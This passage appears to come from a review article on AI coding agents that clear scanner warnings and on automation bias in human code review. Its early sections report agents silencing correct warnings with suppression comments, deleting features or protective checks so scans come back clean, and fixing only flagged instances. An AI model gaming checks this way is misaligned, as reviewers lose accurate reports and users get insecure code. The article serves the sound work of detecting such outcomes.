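*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent designed to fix or suppress SonarQube warnings in Java projects. The agent changes the code if it judges a warning correct; otherwise it adds the comment `//NOSONAR`, which silences every SonarQube warning on that line. The system accepts a change if the project builds, the warning is gone, no new ones have appeared and the tests pass. A suppression comment meets all these conditions even when the warning was correct, because it does not affect how the program runs.

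The agent judged 304 of 1,000 warnings to be false. The researchers checked 100 of these verdicts by hand and found that the agent had silenced 19 correct warnings. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, and only about 3% of the warnings concerned security. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but the approval process would not detect the ones it does make.

Suppression comments are the easiest trick for a reviewer to spot, because they appear in the changed lines. Searching for `NOSONAR`, `nosec` (Bandit's version) and `nosemgrep` takes seconds, and both Bandit and Semgrep can be set to ignore suppression comments. An annotation on a whole class needs more care, because it can also silence warnings about code added later.

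### Deleted features and missing checks

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how often agents clear a defect by deleting the feature that contains it. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests for ten open-source projects. Most broke a project-specific rule, such as that code handling stored data must not import code for web pages, or that every new command needs a test. Claude Code, running on one of three models, had to repair each pull request five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that Wynter's company develops.

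A run counted as repaired only if all the planted defects were gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there:

| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with CodeAssure | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, with CodeAssure | Feature removed, CodeAssure without its deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 7 of 125 | 19 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 | 29 of 125 |
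| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 | 17 of 125 |

The largest model, Fable, removed the feature most often when it worked alone. A test that checked only whether the defects were gone would have given it a success rate of 80%, not 45%.

The agents working alone had no scanner findings to clear and were told only to review the change and fix any problems. But ordinary findings did not reliably stop agents from deleting features either. CodeAssure has a separate check that reports when an agent has removed a file from the pull request. With this check off and all other findings on, Haiku removed features more often than it had alone, and Sonnet about as often.

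Deletions of this kind are hard to notice in review because a pull request shows how the code differs from the shared version, not from the model's first draft. If an agent writes a new file and deletes it before submitting, the reviewer sees no deletion and has to notice that something is missing.

Smaller deletions got past CodeAssure's check too. Among 851 apparent repairs, 21 had kept the file but removed the behaviour that the pull request was meant to add. They involved a kind of code that looks roughly like this:

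```python
from services.quota import check_quota

class UploadRequest(BaseModel):
    size: int

    @field_validator("size")
    def within_quota(cls, value):
        return check_quota(value)
```

Suppose the project forbids this file from importing anything from `services`. A proper repair would move the size check somewhere the import is allowed. Deleting the import and the last three lines also satisfies the rule, but then the program accepts uploads of any size.

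*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) calls the loss of a protection without any scanner warning "latent security degradation". In its experiments, GPT-4o produced 96 series of program revisions. According to Kadam, the rate of such losses was 20.8% with a filter that rejected revisions triggering new warnings and 12.5% without it. The difference rests on few cases, but it gives no sign that the filter helped. A more elaborate system that also checked for removed protections reduced the rate to 2.1%. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) recommends that a person review the code after at most three rounds of revision by a model alone.

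Wynter's experiment also shows how a model can come to rely on the list of findings. One pull request had added a required argument to a shared function, which broke four existing calls. CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, and CodeAssure then reported nothing more. Without CodeAssure, Haiku had repaired all four calls every time. The two larger models avoided the mistake by giving the argument a default value.

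Wynter also ran nine free tools, including Semgrep, SonarQube and the usual linters for each language, and together they detected 8 of the 31 defects. A loop that gave the model only their findings could have ended with a clean scan and 23 defects remaining. But these tools ran with their standard rules, while CodeAssure had been set up with each project's own rules, including the types that Wynter had broken. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing a project's rules, but doesn't show that CodeAssure analyses code better.

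The checker also helped reviewers when the code had no defects. Wynter included five defect-free pull requests, and agents working alone changed the code in most of these runs. Agents using CodeAssure, which reported nothing to fix, left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. The agents' instructions also differed, which may explain part of this.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A final clean scan looks the same whichever way the warnings went away, so the reviewer needs a record of what happened before it. For each warning, the record should contain the flagged code, the message, and the code that replaced it. Different outcomes then call for different checks:

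| How the warning went away | Visible in the pull request? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Only the repaired code | Compare it with the flagged version and try an attack |
| Flaw in a new form | Yes, but without a warning | Follow the value by hand, use a different kind of tool, or try an attack |
| Suppression comment | Yes | Run the scanner with suppression comments turned off |
| Deleted feature or check | Often not, if the code was new | Compare with the first draft and test what the request asked for |

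Sorting a long record makes it easier to review. *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (2023) describes a system in which a second model scores each proposed fix from 0 to 3, with 0 for changes unrelated to the warning. Lunghi and colleagues suggest requiring the model either to fix each warning or to explain why the task needs the flagged code. The reviewer would then have an explanation to check instead of an unexplained change, although Lunghi and colleagues have not tested whether models would give good reasons.

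The reviewer also needs a result from a tool that the model has not used and that is different enough from the one it has. Steering used only Semgrep, but on RiskyPy it also lowered the share of DeepSeek's programs with a Bandit warning from 90% to 31%, the same figures as for Semgrep. The two scanners share rules for the most common dangerous patterns in these tasks, so code that avoids one scanner's pattern will often avoid the other's, and Bandit's result is not independent confirmation. Data-flow analysis, or a test that attacks the running program, is a better second check, as long as nobody feeds its results back to the model too.

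## How tool output changes what a reviewer finds

Even if the model has never seen a scan, the scan's usefulness depends on how the reviewer uses it. A list of warnings can lead a reviewer to a flaw they would have missed, but they may also search less carefully in code the list doesn't flag.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong recommendations (commission errors) and to miss problems the aid does not report (omission errors). In the usual definition, by Mosier and colleagues, people use the aid's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes this definition and the names of the two errors.

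A reviewer could make both errors on this small change, which lets customers attach a note to an invoice:

```python
@app.post("/api/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/note")
@login_required
def set_note(invoice_id):
    sql = "UPDATE " + INVOICE_TABLE + " SET note = %s WHERE id = %s"
    cursor.execute(sql, (request.form["note"], invoice_id))
    return "", 204
```

The scanner flags the fourth line under a rule against building SQL text from parts. If `INVOICE_TABLE` is a fixed constant, the warning is false, and a reviewer who demands a rewrite because of it makes a commission error. The real flaw is that any logged-in customer can change the note on anyone's invoice. A reviewer makes an omission error by approving the change once the SQL warning is resolved, assuming the scanner would have reported any other problem.

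The same reviewer can rely on a scanner both too little and too much. Reviewers who check warnings soon learn how many are false, but they rarely find out how many flaws the tool missed. They may therefore dismiss a correct warning because earlier ones were wrong, and still treat code without a warning as safe.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured these errors in 120 medical students. Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients, using software that could warn about dangerous prescriptions. Every case included one medicine the patient should not have received. Sometimes the software gave no alerts, sometimes it gave a correct one, and sometimes it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one.

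| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Danger missed, safe medicine flagged | 78% | 64% |

The 8% in the second row are cases where students overrode a correct alert, so the same group both ignored correct alerts and followed false ones. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* reports both kinds of error among six readers of chest X-rays, who dismissed 32 of 192 correct computer marks and accepted 16 false ones.

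With the faulty software, the share of dangerous medicines that students caught fell from 51% to 22%. The missing alert may not explain the whole drop, because these cases also contained a false alert. Some students may have dealt with the false alert and assumed they had found the problem. This could happen in code review too, when a scanner flags something harmless next to a real flaw. But the participants were students using unfamiliar software, so the size of the effect may differ for experienced reviewers.

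### How much a reviewer can relax

CodeQL found 34% of the flaws in the 1,080 GPT-4o programs. Suppose a reviewer working alone would find 50%, and is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not CodeQL reports it. Out of 100 flaws, CodeQL reports 34 and the reviewer finds half of the other 66, so together they find 67. This assumes that the reviewer accepts every correct warning and searches the unflagged code as carefully as before.

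In general, if the tool finds a share *t* of the flaws and the reviewer finds a share *u* of those the tool missed, then

combined catch = *t* + (1 − *t*)*u*.

With *t* at 34%, the combined catch depends on the reviewer's care as follows:

| Reviewer's catch among unflagged flaws | Combined catch |
|---|---|
| 50% (as careful as without the tool) | 67% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 24% | 50% |
| 10% | 41% |

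A reviewer who catches about 24% of the flaws CodeQL misses breaks even, finding as many flaws in total with CodeQL as without it. The students' detection rate fell to 22% when the software missed the danger. A reviewer whose rate also fell to 22% would find about 49% of all the flaws with CodeQL, slightly fewer than without it. If the reviewer also dismissed 8% of the correct warnings, as the students did, the break-even point would rise from 24% to 28%.

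When a tool finds few flaws, a much smaller drop in the reviewer's own detection rate cancels its benefit. Scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the flaws on one benchmark that Lunghi and colleagues used. At that rate, the benefit disappears if the share of flaws the reviewer catches in unflagged code falls from 50% to 47%. On RiskyPy, the tools flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, so a reviewer who accepted every correct warning and searched nothing else would still do better than one who caught 50% without a tool.

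A reviewer cannot tell from the warnings how many flaws a change contains. A change with three warnings might have three flaws in total or thirty.

### When tool and reviewer find the same flaws

The 67% also depends on the assumption that the reviewer is no better at finding the flaws CodeQL reports than the ones it misses. The next table keeps CodeQL at 34 flaws out of 100 and the reviewer at 50, but varies how many they have in common:

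| | Flaws the reviewer alone finds among the 34 reported | Among the 66 missed | Together, with the same care | Together, if the reviewer finds half as many unflagged flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 34 | 16 | 50 | 42 |
| Independent | 17 | 33 | 67 | About 50 |
| No overlap | 0 | 50 | 84 | 59 |

In the top row, the tool reports only flaws that the reviewer would have found anyway. Without the tool, the reviewer catches 24% of the other flaws, which is the break-even point, so if the reviewer checks any less carefully with the tool, the result is worse than having no tool.

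Some evidence suggests that reviewers and scanners find more of the same flaws than they would if their findings were independent. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 Chromium OS reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws they could recognize from a few lines, such as an unsafe function or a wrongly calculated buffer size. They more often missed flaws that required running the code or understanding more of the program, including authentication problems. Pattern rules also do best on flaws visible in a few lines. Data-flow analysis may add more, since faulty input validation was among the flaws reviewers tended to miss.

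Comments from language models seem to overlap little with those of human reviewers. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests and repeated only 10% of the improvements human reviewers had suggested. About 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems, but these mostly concerned code quality, and the human reviewers may not have tried to list every problem.

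Mammography provides a direct test of combining a program with human readers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a program marked the cancer in 51.6% of the cases that had one, and 19 radiologists working without it identified cancer in 32.2% of their readings of such cases. If the two were independent and the radiologists accepted every correct mark, together they would find about 67%. With the program's marks, the radiologists found 42.1%, less than the program alone, so they must have dismissed many correct marks. They also recalled more healthy women for further tests, 23.9% with the marks compared with 16.9% without them.

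### 29 developers and a GPT-4 review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest experiment in code review. Twenty-nine developers, all but one working professionals at the time, did 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the 12 programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, but some were bugs, such as a function for hexadecimal numbers that used base 8 instead of 16.

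Each of the three conditions had 24 reviews. In the first, developers worked without help. In the second, they started from a review written by GPT-4, whose comments they could keep, change or delete. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was generated automatically.

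| | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided (mean) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept, on average, 89% of the issues the model flagged. The mean counts give a somewhat lower share, 81% (7.1 of 8.8 issues), perhaps because the 89% is an average over individual reviews. Keeping an issue is a commission error only if the issue is wrong, and the researchers did not count how many of the kept issues were wrong.

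The GPT-4 reviews included 42% of the planted problems on average. With these reviews, the developers found 50% of the planted problems, the same as without help. They would have found about 71% if they had searched the rest of the code as well as they did alone and the overlap had been no more than chance. The extra issues in their reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3 and gave the planted problems an average of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other issues that GPT-4 raised.

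Where the developers commented is stronger evidence that they relaxed than the equal medians, because the result would also be 50% if GPT-4 mainly named problems that they would have found anyway. Reviews written without help covered 484 different lines in total, while those that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371. Individual reviews did not cover significantly fewer lines, but developers who started from the same automated review tended to comment on the same places. A team that assigns two reviewers to a change so that one can catch what the other misses may therefore gain less from the second reviewer if both start from the same list.

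The developers saved no time with either kind of automated review. Their average times were longer, though not by a statistically significant amount. Even when every comment was correct, they still had to read each one and check it against the code. Their confidence was about the same whether the review listed 42% of the planted problems or all of them, so a reviewer's confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether the automated review missed anything.

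With 24 reviews per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The published regression is consistent with the GPT-4 review having anywhere from halved to doubled the odds of finding a planted problem. If the chance of finding a problem was 50% without the GPT-4 review, it could have been anywhere from about 33% to 67% with it.

The aid was also a general review by GPT-4 rather than scanner output, and few of the planted problems concerned security. Scanner warnings are usually shorter and name a specific weakness, which could make them easier to check. Because scanners apply fixed rules, a reviewer may also more readily believe that the tool has covered every weakness of that kind. GPT-4 is now an old model, and reviewers may have better reason to trust a current one.

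There appears to be no replication of the 2024 experiment published in 2025 or 2026, and no comparable experiment with scanner output. In their October 2026 benchmark of review agents, Yang and colleagues still cited the 2024 experiment as the evidence against trusting automated reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written changes.

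Tufano and colleagues summarize two older experiments in which help during review had more favourable results. Spadini and colleagues showed developers and students existing review comments before they began, which helped them find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Hanam and colleagues gave 11 people a tool that traces which other parts of a program a change affects, and they worked faster and found more bugs with it. The tool helped them understand the change, whereas a list of issues mainly gives reviewers places to look, but 11 participants are too few to show that this difference matters.

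Developers describe the omission error in surveys. One developer who used the review bot in the trial by Cihan and colleagues warned that reviewers might think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed often worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower.

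### Reading flagged functions first

A reviewer without time to read a whole change carefully could use a tool's warnings to decide where to begin. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, tested this idea on 815 code changes that had contributed to 319 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They ran five free tools: CodeChecker, CodeQL, Cppcheck, Flawfinder and Infer.

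The best single tool, Flawfinder, gave a warning in at least one vulnerable function for 52% of the changes. All five tools together did so for 78%, and for the other 22% no tool flagged a vulnerable function. (The last two figures refer to the 697 changes in which the researchers could locate a vulnerable function.)

These shares count any warning in the right function, whatever it was about. When the warning also had to name the right broad type of weakness, Flawfinder's share fell from 52% to 38%. The researchers then read 400 of the warnings in vulnerable functions, and only 7% clearly described the actual vulnerability at the right line. A reviewer could therefore use most of these warnings only as a hint to read the function.

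To estimate what the hint is worth, Charoenwet and colleagues simulated a reviewer who stops after a quarter of the changed code. They compared reading the functions in the order in which they appear with reading the flagged ones first, ranked by the number, density or severity of the warnings. The largest gains were modest:

- With CodeQL, the share of functions read that were vulnerable rose by 12%.
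- With CodeChecker, the share of vulnerable functions that the reviewer reached rose by 5.7%, which was not statistically significant.
- With CodeQL, the amount of code to read before the first vulnerable function fell by 13%.

All three are relative changes, so if a reviewer would have reached 40% of the vulnerable functions, a gain of 5.7% raises that to about 42%. Flawfinder warned about more vulnerable functions than any other tool, but it also warned about many functions that weren't vulnerable, so ranking functions by how many warnings it gave them put the vulnerable ones later on average than the original order did.

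The simulation involved no human reviewers. It counts a vulnerability as found when the simulated reviewer reaches the vulnerable function, but a real reviewer might see that the warning is false or irrelevant and move on. Charoenwet and colleagues advise reading flagged functions carefully whatever the warning is about.

In an experiment with 106 participants, cited by Tufano and colleagues, Fregnan and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to notice a bug in a file they read early. Putting flagged functions first could therefore help reviewers find the flaws in them, but it moves unflagged functions later in the review, including vulnerable ones the tools missed.

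### Code labelled as model-written

A label that marks code as generated also shows reviewers where to look. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt it had supposedly received, though people had written all the code. Each passage had a label for only some participants, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

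Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex function of 25 lines, but made almost no difference for very short passages. The typical distance between one point of focus and the next stayed the same, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it in finer detail. Several participants had said in interviews that they reviewed such code more thoroughly.

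The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs, but this was a correlation. The label also marked only certain passages. If a model wrote the whole change, labelling all of it would not help a reviewer decide where to spend more time.

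Reviewers who look more closely at labelled code may look less closely at something else. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who believed that a patch was machine-made looked less at the code and more at the tests. That shift could lead reviewers to miss a security flaw that the tests do not cover.

A label on code does not always change how reviewers judge it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants rated four code samples, each labeled at random with the author's seniority and whether the author had used AI. The AI label did not bias the ratings, although the author's stated seniority did.

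### Reviewing before seeing the warnings

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. They did not test this, but Kunar (2022) tested the same idea with mammograms in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. People without medical training searched for cancers, which were present in one image in ten. A computer marked suspicious areas but was sometimes wrong. Participants missed fewer cancers overall, with no more false alarms, when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared with the image.

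Kunar also tested making the marks optional, and participants used them in only 34% of cases. A team that wants its reviewers to see the warnings should probably build that step into the review tool.

Showing tool output after the reviewer's own search may also create a new kind of reliance. Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people initially examined less of an image if they knew that the computer's marks would follow. They may have relied on the marks to catch what they missed. In the CodeQL example, the share of flaws the reviewer finds alone would have to fall from 50% to 24% to cancel the benefit.

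Reviewing code takes longer and requires more reasoning than looking for a mark on an image, so these results may not carry over. Developers may also dislike the order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the company WirelessCar in which developers tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The abstract doesn't report how many flaws they found.

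Most code hosting services show automated comments as soon as they are ready, so a team would have to hide them until the reviewer had finished. It would make sense to hide the pass mark from a clean scan as well, because it too can lead the reviewer to think there is nothing left to find.

### Asking for security, with or without a checklist

Reviewers can also miss unflagged flaws because they are not looking for security problems. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners what kinds of issue they focus on in review. Only nine mentioned security, but once the survey brought it up, 111 said they always consider it.

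Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether instructions affect what reviewers find. Each of 150 participants reviewed a 160-line Java change with two vulnerabilities. The program wrote users' passwords to an error log and hashed passwords with MD5, an old and insecure method. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were asked to look for security problems. Of those three, one group also had to work through a general checklist with 22 items, and another had to work through a checklist with seven items that all applied to the change.

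| Instructions | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with the general checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 46% | 68% |

(For the last figure the paper prints 61%, but its counts are 28 of 41 participants, or 68%.)

Asking participants to look for security problems accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The share of vulnerabilities found rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues describe participants who were asked as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Neither checklist significantly improved on the request alone, even though both had items about these two vulnerabilities. With about 40 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit from the checklists.

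This experiment did not include a scanner, so it does not show whether the instruction would still work for reviewers who have seen a clean scan. Some uninstructed participants relied on an imagined safeguard. One who missed the use of MD5 explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment". A real scan could strengthen that assumption. The instruction's effect might also fade if it appeared on every pull request.

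Even so, this is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because it measures the flaws people found while reviewing code. The request also takes almost no effort, and it helped most with the logged passwords. A simple pattern rule can detect a call to MD5, but to detect the logging flaw, a tool has to determine that the text of the failed database command contains a password.

### Stating what the tool did not check

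A clean scan would be less misleading if the report listed what the tool does not check. For a change to invoice editing, for example, the report could state that the scanner checked for SQL injection but had no rule about who may edit an invoice. No experiment seems to have tested whether such statements help reviewers find more problems.

General warnings about a tool's limits do not seem to be enough. Lyell and colleagues told the students in their experiment that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which was available throughout the task. The students still missed 78% of the dangerous medicines that the software did not flag. The researchers had not told them which kinds of danger the software could detect, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a more specific warning would have worked better.

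Braz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which many developers missed a common vulnerability in a first review, but a significant number of them found it after the researchers told them it was there. This suggests that telling reviewers what to look for might help. A scanner cannot give such a precise hint about a flaw it has missed. It can only list the kinds of weakness for which it has no rule, and reviewers could start to skip a long list if it appeared on every change.

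It is also difficult to list accurately what a scanner does not check. A scanner with a rule for SQL injection can still miss cases, as CodeQL's results on generated code show. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found that more than half of the papers describing them do not systematically report the tools' limitations. A team could instead write its own statement, phrased as a task for the reviewer, such as "Check who may edit this invoice, because the scanner does not." This would combine information about the gap with the kind of direct request that worked for Braz and colleagues, although nobody appears to have tested the combination.
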